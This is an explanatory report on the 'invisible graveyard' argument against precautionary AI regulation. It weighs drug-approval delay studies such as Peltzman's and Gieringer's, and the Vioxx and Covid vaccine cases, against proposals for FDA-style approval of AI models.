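# The invisible graveyard argument against precautionary AI regulation

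## What the argument claims

The invisible graveyard argument is an objection to rules that hold a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe. It grew out of criticism of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must find a medicine safe and effective before a company may sell it. Doctors, relatives and reporters can often trace a death from an approved drug's side effects to the drug, but hardly anyone connects the review with the death of a patient whose disease a drug still under review would have treated. Critics of the FDA say the "invisible graveyard" holds these unrecognised victims, who die because a useful product came late or was never made.

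Since 2023, economists, investors and policy analysts have used the same reasoning to argue against precautionary regulation of AI. Such regulation restricts a technology until its developer or a regulator has evidence that it is safe, even if no one has shown that it causes harm. These critics usually object to pre-market approval, which bars the sale of a product until a regulator judges it acceptable. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the typical case. AI can help read scans, flag rare diseases, match patients to clinical trials and speed up the search for drugs, so an agency that delays a model delays all of these uses. The essay concludes that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because the model has uses across the whole economy.

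The full argument has five steps:

1. AI would avert deaths, through new medicines, better diagnosis, safer machines and greater wealth.
2. Precautionary rules make these benefits arrive later, or prevent them altogether.
3. Some people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths are a cost of the rules.
4. Regulators and the public overlook these deaths, because nobody can point to the victims.
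5. Rules are therefore stricter than they would be if their makers counted every death.

Steps 1 to 3 concern technology and its effects, and in principle one could check them by counting. Steps 4 and 5 concern how institutions behave. Step 5 also holds only if nothing pushes regulators towards too little caution, an assumption its proponents seldom state. A regulator who overlooks deaths from delay might also overlook the deaths that caution prevents, or give in to an industry that wants to sell its products.

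### Where the idea and the phrase come from

The reasoning is much older than the FDA. In his July 1850 pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat argued that a bad economist considers only the visible effect of a policy, while a good one also considers the effects that must be foreseen. In his example, a boy breaks his father's window. Onlookers console the father by saying that glaziers need work, and the glazier does earn six francs. But the father can no longer spend those six francs on something else, such as shoes. The shoemaker loses an order without knowing it, and the community is poorer by one window. In the argument about drugs, the patient who dies waiting corresponds to the shoemaker.

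Bastiat qualified his own lesson in a way that its modern users tend to leave out. In his next chapter he considers an army of a hundred thousand men that costs taxpayers a hundred million francs. If the country needs the army for its security, he has no objection, since it is then "a benefit purchased at the price of a sacrifice". He objects only to people who present the expense itself as a gain because it gives soldiers and their suppliers a living. A safety rule also involves a sacrifice for security, so on Bastiat's reasoning its makers must count the unseen losses but may still find the rule worthwhile.

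The phrase "invisible graveyard" developed over decades. In CEI's *Deadly Overcaution*, an article of about 1990 from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Sam Kazman responded to the FDA's announcements of new medicines by asking, if a drug will start saving lives tomorrow, "how many people died yesterday waiting for the agency to act?" He called the dead "invisible" from the standpoint of media and politics. The economist Walter Williams wrote of the agency's "invisible victims" in a 2011 newspaper column. The graveyard metaphor had appeared in print by August 2015, when the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in FEE's *A Deadly Caution*, published by the Foundation for Economic Education, that after a failure to approve a good drug "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". In *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims* (2018), Williams explained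 the phrase as an existing term.

The Covid-19 pandemic brought the idea to a wider public. In *The Invisible Graveyard is Invisible No More* (2021), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes, Alex Tabarrok recalled that only a few people, mostly libertarians, had once been able to see the invisible graveyard. Slow approval of home tests and vaccines had since persuaded commentators well outside that circle. Maxwell Tabarrok's *How many people are in the invisible graveyard?* (2022) tried to estimate how many lives an earlier vaccine rollout might have saved.

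### Two errors, and why regulators fear one of them

A regulator deciding whether to approve a product can make two kinds of error. An error of approval lets a harmful product through, and an error of delay holds back or blocks a product that would have done more good than harm. This report avoids the statistical terms "type I" and "type II" because Tabarrok uses "type I" for the error of approval, while Williams uses it for the error of delay.

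Approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one can both kill, but officials are more likely to be blamed for the first. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, illustrates this with an imaginary boy named Tommy. If a new drug's side effects kill Tommy, television crews film him in hospital and interview his parents, and the officials who approved the drug face censure. If Tommy instead dies of a disease that a drug under review would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug exists. The manufacturers know most about the drug, but according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they hesitate to speak up for fear of antagonising the agency or alarming their investors.

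FDA officials have described pressure to be cautious about approving drugs. Alexander Schmidt, the agency's commissioner, said in 1974 that he could not find one case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while the hearings criticising approvals were too many to count. Henry Miller, a physician, headed the team that reviewed recombinant human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

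Mistaken approvals are also easier to discover than mistaken refusals. Once a drug is on sale, doctors see what it does to patients, and the agency or the maker can withdraw it or add a warning. A drug that nobody may sell produces no such evidence, so a mistaken refusal may never be corrected. Tabarrok adds that strict rules reduce the number of drugs that companies develop, because larger trials cost more.

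AIDS was the major exception. Patients knew that experimental drugs existed, organised, and demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988. The agency then eased access to unapproved treatments somewhat. This fits the theory rather well, since the rules loosened after the victims of delay became visible.

However, most of this evidence comes from the agency's opponents, and it consists of testimony and anecdotes, which make a bias towards delay plausible but don't measure it. The people whom caution saves are just as hard to identify as those whom it kills. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad, never went on sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval. No American can know that her decision spared them. Kelsey received a presidential medal, but only after the birth defects in other countries had shown that her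 caution was justified.

Whether a standard is too strict therefore depends on how the harms of the two errors compare, which can vary from case to case. Tabarrok's 2015 article rests on a study by Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo, who weighed the harm of approving an ineffective therapy against the harm of rejecting an effective one. Trials conventionally accept a 2.5 percent chance of passing a therapy that does not work. For pancreatic cancer, where patients have little to lose, they calculated a best figure of 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 percent, so the usual standard is slightly too lax for that disease.

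### The accounting

Applied to AI, the comparison comes down to two products:

**Lives lost to a rule = D × k × A**

**Lives saved by the rule = ΔP × N**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | the delay that the rule causes, in years |
| k | the share of that delay that reaches the people whom the technology would save |
| A | the deaths that the technology would avert each year once in use |
| ΔP | the fall in the probability of human extinction that the rule brings about |
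| N | the number of people at stake |

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule delays an AI model for drug discovery by one year (D = 1). Clinical trials and building factories take up more of the development time, so the medicine reaches patients only three months later (k = 0.25). If the medicine would avert 400,000 deaths a year, the rule results in 1 × 0.25 × 400,000 = 100,000 deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule prevents as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowers the probability of extinction by 100,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in 80,000, which is called the break-even risk reduction.

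Each of these quantities is hard to estimate. A, for instance, is easy to overstate. In December 2020 Tabarrok posted reminders that 14,696 Americans had died of Covid-19 since Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation of its vaccine. Faster approval would have saved fewer people than that, since doses were scarce at first and a vaccine takes weeks to protect anyone. A also depends on what people use in the meantime. Marginal Revolution's *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), which discusses work by the economist Casey Mulligan, notes that delay does less harm when there are effective substitutes. But substitutes can also be unsafe, and nobody ran randomised trials of school closures, which served as a substitute while the vaccines were under review. If the rules make a product so expensive that nobody ever develops it, D has no end, and the calculation needs a cut-off date.

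The term for lives saved by a rule, ΔP × N, covers only extinction. If the rule also prevents accidents or attacks, the lives saved that way should also be counted. ΔP could be negative if a delay made AI more dangerous.

Most of the dispute is about the values of these five quantities, and the rest is about whether it is legitimate to add up lives this way. The lives lost to delay would be actual deaths, spread over the years. The lives saved are an expected number, since the rule very probably makes no difference to anyone's survival but has a small chance of affecting everyone's. Counting deaths also gives the death of a ninety-year-old the same weight as that of a five-year-old. N could include only people now alive or also everyone who might live later, whose number would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Some hold that causing a death is different from withholding a rescue,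 while the investor Marc Andreessen has described deaths as a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was stopped from doing so.

### Three strengths of claim

Proponents move between three conclusions that need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak claim is that safety rules have hidden harms, including deaths, which the people who make the rules should count. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant, roughly makes this claim when he writes that delaying safety improvements powered by AI "will cost lives" and asks that existing safety standards apply whether or not a product uses AI. Accepting the weak claim requires only steps 1 to 3 and some positive value for D × k × A. The same demand can also be made of a regulator who wants to restrict vaccines. *The FDA kills far more people than vaccines do* criticizes an FDA official for citing at least ten children's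 deaths as grounds for stricter approvals without comparing them with the benefits.

The strong claim is that the hidden harms of precautionary rules usually exceed their benefits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes this claim in its title. Supporting it requires estimates of both the harms and the benefits, and evidence that a rule causes deaths supplies only the first. Someone may accept the strong claim for medicines and reject it for AI, or accept it for narrow AI, built for one kind of task, and reject it for the most capable general models.

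The strongest claim is that slowing AI is wrong even if going ahead carries a substantial risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), comes closest to defending this claim in detail. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models suggest that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". This result assumes a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist.

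Safety advocates direct their main replies at this claim. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) rejects the analogy with weighing a new drug against its side effects, because the risks of AI are global and extinction is permanent. It proposes developing AI slowly until the existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. By the accounting above, that standard is very demanding. For 8 billion people, a 0.001 percent risk amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so removing the last of it would not justify a delay that caused more deaths than that, unless future generations count as well. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since humanity could take the time to do the work properly and have the benefits later. That answers people who fear losing the benefits permanently,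 but it does not help those who would die before the benefits arrived.

### Four things called "slowing AI"

The phrase "slowing AI" covers measures that could cause anything from almost no delay to decades of it. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities, and that his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. Nobody can assign a value to D from such a statement until someone names the measure.

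Disclosure duties require developers to give information to a regulator or the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes one such duty in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. A developer can do this while selling its model, so the duty causes almost no direct delay, although it takes staff time.

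Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the strict form of testing before release "approval regulation". Under it, the developer must carry out a minimum set of experiments, and a government licence depends at least partly on the results. Here D is the time that the tests and the decision add, which may be weeks or years and may recur with every new model.

A temporary pause stops the work itself for a set period. An open letter of March 2023 called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also asked developers to build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The magazine Reason objected that meeting this condition would require nearly perfect foresight. The condition also has no end date, so people who agreed on the six-month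 pause could still disagree by many years about the delay D.

A long ban forbids some kind of AI for years or indefinitely. Yudkowsky, writing in TIME on the day the letter appeared, thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too little. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. That implies a D of ten years if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and zero if it would arrive in 2040 anyway. A long ban need not cover all AI. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and have developers build other kinds of AI instead. If those other kinds can find the cures, A for such a ban includes only the deaths that could not be averted without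 the forbidden systems.

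## What delay in drug approval has cost

Most estimates of the harm from delay concern two American laws. The Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster, also required them to prove that the drug worked. The amendments gave the agency its first control over experimental drugs in testing. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) estimates that developing a drug cost about $24 million in 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Development time rose from a couple of years to most of a decade.

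### The fall in new drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first well-known cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, drugs whose active ingredient nobody has sold before, and estimated how many companies would have introduced without the amendments. According to Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Peltzman projected 41 a year from trends in the drug market, about as many as in the 1950s. Companies introduced 16 a year, about 60 percent fewer. He also compared the United States with Britain, where the amendments did not apply, and found that American introductions had fallen 54 percent relative to British ones.

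The missing drugs are a loss only if they would have been useful, since Congress wanted to keep useless drugs off the market. Peltzman therefore looked for signs that the FDA was screening out useless drugs. If it was, drugs introduced after the 1962 amendments should have kept their sales better than earlier drugs did as doctors gained experience with them, but they did not. Drugs that the American Medical Association judged ineffective also made up a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments than before.

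He then estimated consumer surplus, which is a product's value to its buyers minus the price they pay. By his figures, consumers lost $350 to $450 million because of the amendments and gained about $100 million by avoiding useless drugs. He compared the net loss to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions.

The fall in new drugs is well documented, but its cause is less certain. Gieringer, who agreed with Peltzman's conclusion, noted that the fall began some months before the amendments took effect and that new drugs also declined in other countries. Companies may have become more careful on their own because thalidomide had alarmed the public. The British comparison weakens this objection, since a general scare should have affected both countries. Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, also attributed a 60 percent reduction in new drugs to regulation. It is fairly safe to conclude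 that the stricter rules reduced the number of new drugs, though perhaps by less than Peltzman thought.

The tax figure is less reliable because Peltzman inferred the value of drugs from what people paid for them. Gieringer objected that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often sold extremely well.

Mulligan tested Peltzman's conclusion on generic drugs. The FDA has already judged their active ingredients effective, so a barrier to entry does little to protect patients from useless products. In 2015 the median generic took 42 months to win approval. After reforms in 2017, approvals rose from 1,286 over two years to 1,754 over the next two, and prescription prices, which had been rising faster than inflation, fell behind it. Prices fell even faster in the following two years, when approvals slowed, so something else must also have pushed them down. Mulligan calculated that consumers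 gained more from competition than they lost through weaker incentives to invent drugs, though this result concerns money rather than lives.

Many economists share Peltzman's view. *Quotations*, a page on a website critical of the FDA, lists 35 who favour looser approval of drugs or medical devices and three who do not. The list draws on published judgments, so it leaves out economists who never wrote on the subject.

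### From drug lag to a death toll

In 1974 William Wardell and Louis Lasagna found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to prescribe than British doctors, and they blamed the FDA's stricter rules. The delay between a medicine reaching patients in one country and in another became known as the drug lag. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four of the five foreign countries it examined. The lag in those decades is among the firmest findings in this literature because establishing it requires little more than comparing dates, but estimating how many deaths it caused is much harder.

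In the best-known attempt, Gieringer listed diseases that new drugs had helped fight and, with help from physicians and pharmacologists, estimated how much of the fall in deaths between 1950 and 1977 was due to drugs introduced in that period. The total was 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by 1977.

Spread over 27 years, that is 1.9 to 3.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 for each year of progress, or 3,700 to 7,600 lives in a population of 200 million. A country that receives every drug one year late is always one year of progress behind, so it loses about that many lives every year, or 37,000 to 76,000 in a decade. Leaving out tuberculosis, whose main drugs arrived before 1950, lowers the range to between 32,000 and 65,000. The FDA was taking 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, and Gieringer scaled the figures to those times to get his range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade.

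To estimate the benefits of regulation, Gieringer collected the drug accidents since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people. Most had happened in countries with looser rules. If its casualty rate had matched that of other developed countries, the United States would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries over thirty years. Gieringer estimated that the FDA's stricter rules prevented about 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 at most. Most of these would have been injuries, so the number of lives saved is far smaller.

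Gieringer measured the harm from delay against having no review at all, but the benefit of review against the reviews that other countries carried out. This mismatch matters little. Measuring the harm against other countries too, which approved drugs 6 to 18 months sooner, gives an estimate of 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost per decade.

A more serious problem is that he assumes every month of delay in approval postpones all the later benefits by a month, which sets k, the share of the delay that reaches patients, at one in the accounting above. Between 70 and 80 percent of his estimated gain comes from high blood pressure and stroke, and doctors were slow to use the drugs for these conditions after the FDA had approved them. In the early 1960s only about 12 percent of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control. The figure reached 45 percent or more after a public education campaign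 in the early 1970s. Earlier approval would have done little for patients whose doctors were not prescribing the drugs. The FDA had also approved most of the drugs behind his figures before 1962, when reviews were short.

Gieringer acknowledged these weaknesses and noted that his method also omits non-fatal illness. His range is best read as an informed guess at the order of magnitude.

### One drug, several death tolls

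Beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, show why published estimates of deaths from drug delay differ so widely. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks. A trial published seven months earlier had shown that it worked, and the FDA expected it to save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. At that rate, a seven-month delay comes to roughly 3,800 to 5,800 deaths, which Gieringer gave as 4,000 to 5,800.

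Wardell, however, had pointed to clinical evidence for beta blockers as early as 1974. Counting from that year makes the delay seven years and the death toll, by Gieringer's figures, 45,000 to 70,000. The *Wall Street Journal* gave a higher figure in an editorial headed "100,000 Killed", and the FDA's commissioner replied in a letter.

Gieringer's two figures use the same number of lives per year and differ only in D, the length of the delay. The shorter delay runs from a convincing trial to the agency's decision. The longer one also includes the years researchers spent finding out whether the treatment worked. An agency that approved drugs on evidence like that available in 1974 would have approved timolol sooner, but also other drugs that looked promising early and later failed. Counting only the successes therefore exaggerates the benefit of such a policy.

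Both figures also depend on the assumption that patients had no alternative, but the FDA had approved another beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain. American doctors could legally have prescribed it to prevent second heart attacks, although Gieringer thought most were reluctant to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Some patients would also have gone without timolol for a while even after a prompt approval. The seven-month figure is easier to defend, but it is still probably too high.

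### What caution prevented

Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Gieringer estimated that the United States might have had another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties if the FDA had approved it. Frances Kelsey withheld approval under the 1938 law, before Congress passed the amendments that added the efficacy rule Peltzman criticised. Her decision is therefore evidence for reviewing the safety of drugs before sale, but it has little bearing on the efficacy rule.

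Gieringer regarded Americans' escape from thalidomide as largely luck. The drug did no visible harm in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so it might well have passed further laboratory tests. The delay protected Americans because news of the birth defects had time to arrive from Europe. Delay can protect people in this way only if another country uses the drug first.

Gieringer's other cases are mixed. In the 1960s an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler killed about 3,500 people, mostly children, in Britain and elsewhere. The FDA was never asked to approve the concentrated version, and Gieringer again credited luck, though a manufacturer that expects a refusal may not bother to apply. In Japan the diarrhoea drug clioquinol left about 11,000 people with nerve damage. The FDA had ended its over-the-counter sale nine years before Japan banned it, and Gieringer thought an FDA-style review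 could have prevented the Japanese outbreak. The antibiotic chloramphenicol caused fatal reactions in one in 25,000 to 50,000 patients, far too rare for an ordinary clinical trial to detect.

### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provides a better test, because it sped up review without changing the standard of proof. Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, and in return the agency agreed to meet deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. It is well established that the fees made reviews faster. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the user-fee acts. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved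 by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives longer times, 33 months in 1991 and 19 in 2001, but the proportional fall is nearly the same.

Tomas Philipson and his co-authors then asked whether the extra speed was worth its risks. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2006), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Philipson's team put the upper limit on life-years lost at about 56,000, by blaming the acts for every drug later withdrawn for safety reasons and assuming that those drugs had helped nobody.

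The figures for the gain and the loss measure different things, although the gain looks several times as large. Philipson's team estimated the gain from sales data rather than by counting patients who lived longer. They put it at $18 billion to $31 billion for consumers and drug companies together, then converted it into life-years at a rate that works out to $100,000 each. The life-year figure therefore includes the companies' profits. Consumers' share of the gain was $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate. The lower end is slightly below the upper limit for the losses.

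The limit may also be far too low. It depends heavily on the estimated deaths from Vioxx, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved in 1999 and that its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson's team used reports to the FDA from patients, doctors and companies to estimate 1,349 deaths. FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues instead compared heart attacks among Californian patients who took Vioxx with those among patients on similar painkillers. Their results imply between 38,000 and 62,000 deaths nationwide. If each death took away 16 years of life, as Philipson's team assumed, even the lower figure implies a loss of more than 600,000 life-years, twice the largest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

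An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the agency might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. It is therefore unsettled whether the user-fee acts did more good than harm, and by how much. Vioxx also weakens the claim that the victims of a mistaken approval are easy to see, because heart attacks are common and few families would have connected one with an arthritis pill.

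The deadlines themselves are also disputed. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found with colleagues that the FDA approved many drugs just before a deadline and that these drugs had more problems later, including withdrawals, labelling changes and manufacturing revisions (Harvard News Office, 2008). The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received the agency's most severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

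Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few would change the comparison. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined a later version of the analysis. After correcting data errors and allowing for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review of the research, treats Carpenter's result as a potential link. Even if the link is real, it is evidence against rushing to meet a deadline, not against fast review in general. Carpenter and Michael Ting have also argued that a withdrawal doesn't necessarily mean the regulator made a mistake, since some harms could not have been detected before approval. They judge the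 agency by the information it had at the time, as *When Public Health Goes Wrong* recounts.

The drug lag studies described earlier predate these faster reviews. According to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, more than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used an expedited route or a special designation, such as the one for rare diseases. The death tolls from the 1960s and 1970s therefore come from a period when the agency was much slower than it is today.

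### How much proof to demand

A regulator can also reduce delay by accepting weaker evidence. To work out how much weaker it should be, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, whose figures for two cancers appeared earlier, scored the severity of each disease between 0 and 1:

**Severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)**

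They scored the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07 for every disease, then looked for the trial size and pass mark that would minimise total expected harm to patients during and after the trial.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
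| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 percent significance threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and too lax for the other five. Those five include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three-quarters of all the cases studied, yet FEE's article on the results described the FDA as "far too conservative".

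These percentages assume that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working. If only one drug in five works, the same formula gives about 7 percent for pancreatic cancer, still well above the conventional standard. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, later gave ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The general conclusion that patients with deadly and untreatable diseases should accept weaker evidence holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions.

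Approving drugs on weaker evidence lets some useless ones through. Peltzman believed that before 1962 the market dealt with these quickly, because their sales fell within months, but two more recent cases in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggest otherwise. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed tumour growth a little. A later trial did not show that it lengthened patients' lives, and it had life-threatening side effects, but the agency did not revoke the approval until 2011. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, was on the market from 2011 until 2023, when the FDA withdrew approval after a trial had found no meaningful benefit.

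The leukaemia drug Mylotarg is harder to classify. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the FDA approved it early, in 2000, on condition that its maker run a further trial. That trial began only in 2004 and ended early, after it showed no benefit and some patients died from the drug's toxicity. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010. New trials then showed that a different dosing schedule lengthened lives, and the FDA approved a lower-dose version in 2017. Early approval had exposed patients to a harmful dose for a decade, and the withdrawal then deprived others of a drug that could have helped them at the right dose.

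### The Covid-19 vaccines and the drugs nobody developed

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unusually clear case for economists because everyone knew which disease the delayed product would prevent. Mulligan calculated the cost of delaying the vaccines by six months. If the disease kills 500,000 Americans a year and a vaccine prevents 90 percent of those deaths, the delay leads to 225,000 deaths. He valued each life at $2.1 million, well below the usual figure, because the people who died of Covid-19 had on average only about four years of healthy life left. The total cost is $0.47 trillion.

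His second method accounts for how people without a vaccine protect themselves by staying at home, closing schools and putting off medical appointments. These precautions reduce deaths from the delay but add the cost of lost activity. The total rises to between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, most of it from lost activity.

Mulligan used six months as a benchmark and did not measure how long the FDA held up the vaccines. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020 and received authorisation in December, but it needed much of that time for trials. Mulligan also assumed that a delay in approval postpones manufacturing and distribution by the same amount, which overstates the loss if factories can build up stocks during the review. His calculation still shows that a short delay can cause very large losses when a disease is spreading fast. Such cases are rare, so an average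 over ordinary years will miss them.

Nobody can make a similar calculation for drugs that companies never developed. Peltzman's figures imply 25 missing drugs a year, but Mulligan observes that it is hard to know which diseases they would have treated. Gieringer's toll leaves them out because it is based on the fall in deaths due to existing drugs. Some of the missing drugs were probably for rare diseases. By the late 1970s, critics of the FDA were describing "orphan drugs", potentially useful medicines that no company would bring to market because approval would cost more than the sales would earn. Estimates of the lives lost to delay are too low to the extent that such drugs would have worked. The same rules must also have discouraged companies from developing some drugs that would have harmed people, and estimates of the harm that regulation prevents leave out those drugs too.

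## Whether the drug-approval comparison fits AI

The history of drug approval is relevant to AI only if approving an AI model is similar enough to approving a drug. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the two in May 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the administration was considering an order under which some new models would reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

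### Chilson's case against an "FDA for AI"

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. Besides beta blockers and AIDS drugs, he cites two cases in which the FDA held back information. Its procedures delayed testing early in the Covid-19 pandemic. For years it also stopped companies from telling customers what a personal genetic test revealed about their health, though they could report what the same test showed about ancestry. These cases resemble everyday uses of AI more closely than beta blockers do, because a chatbot that explains a symptom also supplies information, which the user can take to a doctor or ignore. The two cases are less relevant to a model that can break into computer systems.

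Chilson objects that delaying a general model would hold up all its uses at once. He also thinks requiring approval might violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech, since AI models produce and convey information. He wants the government to support voluntary testing, common standards and rapid responses to specific threats.

He also points out that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months. But those years run from a drug's discovery to its registration, and the FDA's own review usually takes less than a year. The agency is also responsible for some of the remaining time, because it requires the trials. Carpenter (2024) argues in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the main cost of this kind of regulation comes from the required experiments, not the agency's decision. The delay to an AI model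 would likewise depend on the required tests, and drug development doesn't show how long those would take.

Suppose testing each new AI model before release took three months. Users would get every model three months late, but they would have the previous one in the meantime, so they would lose only the difference between the two. The loss would grow if testing also slowed work on the next model, because the delay would then increase with each generation.

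Chilson's objection about small companies also depends on which models a rule covers. He argues that large firms can pay lawyers and wait a long time for approval, while startups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said convincing the FDA costs about a billion dollars and AI should face at least such a requirement. That expense would ruin almost any startup. But developing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, already costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a rule that covered only those models would exclude few companies that could otherwise compete.

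### The case for approval rules

Emilia Javorsky is a physician who works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, she begins with the drug market before the FDA could block a sale. In 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, poisoned more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the danger, but companies that paid for tests were at a disadvantage against those that didn't. The law removed that disadvantage by requiring every company to test. Patients could then trust new medicines, and investors put more money into developing them.

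Javorsky credits the FDA's rules with American dominance in biotechnology, where the United States accounted for almost 59 percent of the industry's worldwide value in 2021. That dominance is weak evidence for the rules' benefits, since high drug prices and generous research funding could also explain it. Yet she also reports that new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and blames this partly on regulators' growing fear of risk. Approval rules plausibly create trust, but nobody has measured how much of the industry's success is due to that trust.

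The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry's power, instead emphasises the information that drug approval produces. It brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists to discuss what AI policy could learn from the FDA. They considered "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, and the institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on creating a new agency, but it argues that companies learned how their drugs worked because they needed evidence to enter the market. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to publish the analysis behind its approvals. AI developers mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and decide for themselves what to test and what counts as passing.

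A disclosure law could produce some of this information without delaying anything, and AI Now thinks documentation requirements alone would be a large improvement. It still regards approval before sale as the regulator's strongest tool, because companies have the most reason to cooperate while waiting for permission. Carpenter cites a study that supports this, which found that five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

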